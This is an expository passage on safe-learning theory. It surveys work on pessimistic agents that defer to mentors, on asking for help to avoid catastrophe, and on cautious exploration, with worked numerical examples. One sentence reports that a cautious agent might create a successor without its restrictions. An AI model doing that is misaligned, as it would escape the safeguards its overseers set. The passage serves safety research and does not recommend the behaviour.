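Someone still has to try A before data about it exist. If a trial could cause irreversible harm, the earlier calculation may rule it out for the agent. *Safe Learning Under Irreversible Dynamics via Asking for Help* (Plaut, Liévano-Karim and colleagues, 2025) illustrates the difficulty with a choice between two unknown actions, one leading to high reward forever and the other to low reward forever. An agent that knows nothing else cannot guarantee a good result, because avoiding an action may be as harmful as taking it. As a remedy, the paper studies giving the agent a mentor, a person or trusted policy that can take over or show it what to do.

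Cohen and Hutter (2020), in *Pessimism About Unknown Unknowns Inspires Conservatism*, designed an idealized agent of this kind. It starts with a countable list of possible models of the world and gives each a probability. At every step, it takes the most probable models until their total probability exceeds a threshold β, then chooses the policy with the best expected reward under the worst of these models.

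Suppose the agent assigns 90% probability to a model in which A is safe and pays +1, and 10% to a model in which each trial of A has a 1% chance of ending all future reward. With β = 0.95, the agent has to consider both models. At a discount factor of 0.99, the possible danger outweighs A's advantage, so the agent keeps taking B and learns nothing about A. But if a mentor takes A 75 times without harm, the probability of the safe model rises above 95%. The agent can then ignore the dangerous model and take A.

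If A is dangerous, 75 trials have a 53% chance of causing the disaster, whoever takes the action, so the mentor has to know something the agent doesn't, such as that the builders have left the corridor.

To decide whether to ask for help, the agent randomly picks one model of the world and one of the mentor, according to their probabilities. It asks if the mentor would earn more in that world than the agent's pessimistic estimate of its own reward plus a random positive amount, or if that estimate is zero. Cohen and Hutter proved that the agent eventually performs at least about as well as the mentor and that its chance of asking for help falls to zero. The proofs assume that the true world and the mentor's policy are among the models the agent considers, and that true rewards never fall below some positive number.

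They also proved that a sufficiently pessimistic agent is unlikely to be the first to cause any event in a broad class, even if its designers did not think to describe that event. The probability that it never does so is at least:

1 − (1 − β) / w

Here w is the initial probability of a model that matches the real world until the event happens and then gives no reward. If w is one in a million, a 99% guarantee requires β = 0.99999999. At that level of pessimism, the agent also needs far more evidence before it will take A.

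The same protection can make undervaluation permanent. As β approaches 1, the agent becomes almost certain never to take an action that the mentor would never take, so if the mentor avoids A because of the old penalty, the agent will avoid it too. The agent can still improve on a mentor who takes good actions too rarely. In one example, the mentor chooses at random between actions worth 1 and 0.5, and the agent learns to choose the better one more than half the time.

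These results don't show how long learning takes, and the general version of the agent would need an impractical amount of computation. Ebtekar and Cohen (2026), in *Golden Handcuffs make safer AI agents*, simplified the design and proved how quickly its performance approaches that of the best mentor. The true rewards lie between 0 and 1, but their agent considers rewards as low as −L possible. After a long run of good rewards, it therefore sees much more to lose than to gain from trying something new. It hands control to a mentor whenever its predicted value falls to −1 or below.

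The agent also hands control to the mentors at random, to learn from what they do. At step t, it starts one of these handovers with probability t^(−1/3), and the handover lasts ln t / [6(1 − γ)] steps. The table shows the result for γ = 0.99, excluding handovers made for safety.

| Step | Chance of a handover | Length of a handover | Share of steps under a mentor |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 million | 1% | 230 steps | 70% |
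| 1 billion | 0.1% | 345 steps | 26% |
| 1 trillion | 0.01% | 460 steps | 4% |

By the theorem, the mentors' share goes to zero, but it is still more than half after a million steps. With the shorter horizon of γ = 0.9, it would be about 19% at that point.

To keep the agent from ever causing a particular event before a mentor does, L must be at least 2^(K + C), where K is the length in bits of the shortest program that recognizes the event and C is a constant. Each additional bit doubles the required L. A larger L also makes the agent more cautious about harmless new events, because the method cannot distinguish them from bad ones. Ebtekar and Cohen acknowledge that this prevents the agent from taking some benign actions, and that the agent might create a successor without the same restrictions.

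The exact agent is impossible to compute, so a practical version would need a learned approximation. *Approximate Universal Prediction under Interaction* (2026) calculates when such an approximation makes the same decision to defer. The exact value has to differ from the threshold by more than:

(L + 1)b + ζ

Here b is an upper bound on the error in the predicted probabilities of future events, and ζ is the planning error. With L = 100, b = 0.01 and no planning error, the decision is reliable only if the value differs from the threshold by more than 1.01. With L = 1 million, b would have to be 10,000 times smaller for the same reliability. The situations that matter most for safety may also be rare in the training data, which would make them harder to predict accurately.

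### How much help the agent needs

*Avoiding Catastrophe in Online Learning by Asking for Help* (Plaut, Zhu and Russell, 2024) replaces the list of world models with the assumption that if the mentor's action is safe in one situation, it is almost as safe in a similar one. The largest possible difference in safety is proportional to the distance between the situations. The agent tries to maximize its probability of avoiding catastrophe over the entire run.

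This assumption alone is not enough. They proved that an agent that asks for help on a shrinking share of steps can still be almost certain to cause a catastrophe in the worst case, even if the mentor never would. The agent can succeed if the mentor's policy comes from a known class that is simple enough to learn in ordinary tasks that have no catastrophes. For some classes, the situations also have to be random enough. The agent mostly follows a standard learning algorithm, but it asks for help when the current situation is too far from every situation in which it has seen the mentor take the proposed action.

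Both the added risk of catastrophe and the share of steps with a request then approach zero. If n features describe each situation, the bound on the number of requests over T steps grows like T^((4n+1)/(4n+2)), ignoring constants and logarithmic factors. For a million steps, this expression gives 100,000 requests with one feature and about 720,000 with ten. The guarantee is most useful when a few features are enough to tell whether situations are similar.

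The 2025 paper by Plaut and colleagues extended this approach to tasks in which actions permanently affect later states and the agent must also earn reward. It compares the agent with a mentor who starts in the same state and then follows a separate path, so the losses from an early disaster still count even if the agent acts as well as possible afterward. The average reward lost per step and the rate of requests for help both go to zero, even with infinitely many states.

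Matching the mentor does not correct the value of A if the mentor avoids A. The paper describes an earlier result by Kosoy in which the agent can do better than the mentor, given a finite list of possible environments. If the mentor takes only safe actions and has some chance of taking the best one, the agent can approach the best possible reward even if the mentor usually chooses badly. An operator who wants to correct A's value should therefore choose a mentor who knows when A is safe and sometimes takes it.

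### Caution without a mentor

A mentor may be unavailable or too expensive. *Learning When Not to Learn* (Liaw and Plaut, 2025) studies an agent that can always choose between doing nothing, for zero reward, and following an existing policy, which can earn at most 1 but has no limit on its losses. The policy works well in one familiar situation, and its reward changes at a limited rate as situations become less familiar.

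This limit makes some cautious trials possible. Suppose a robot knows that crossing a corridor with an empty tray earns 0.6, and that each additional kilogram changes the reward by at most 0.2. It can then carry up to 3 kilograms without risking a loss. If it earns 0.5 with that load, it can try up to 5.5 kilograms next. Liaw and Plaut's algorithm also accepts limited losses. It tries the policy only within a trusted region where the evidence has not shown it to be harmful. The average reward lost per step goes to zero if situations come independently from a fixed distribution, but learning becomes much slower as the number of features grows.

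They also proved that some caution is necessary. If extremely unfamiliar situations are common enough, an agent that always tries the policy on its first step can have an infinite expected loss. But if every situation is very unfamiliar, no algorithm can guarantee that the average loss goes to zero. The agent then can't try a mild version of the action first, and it can't learn whether the action has become safe by doing nothing.
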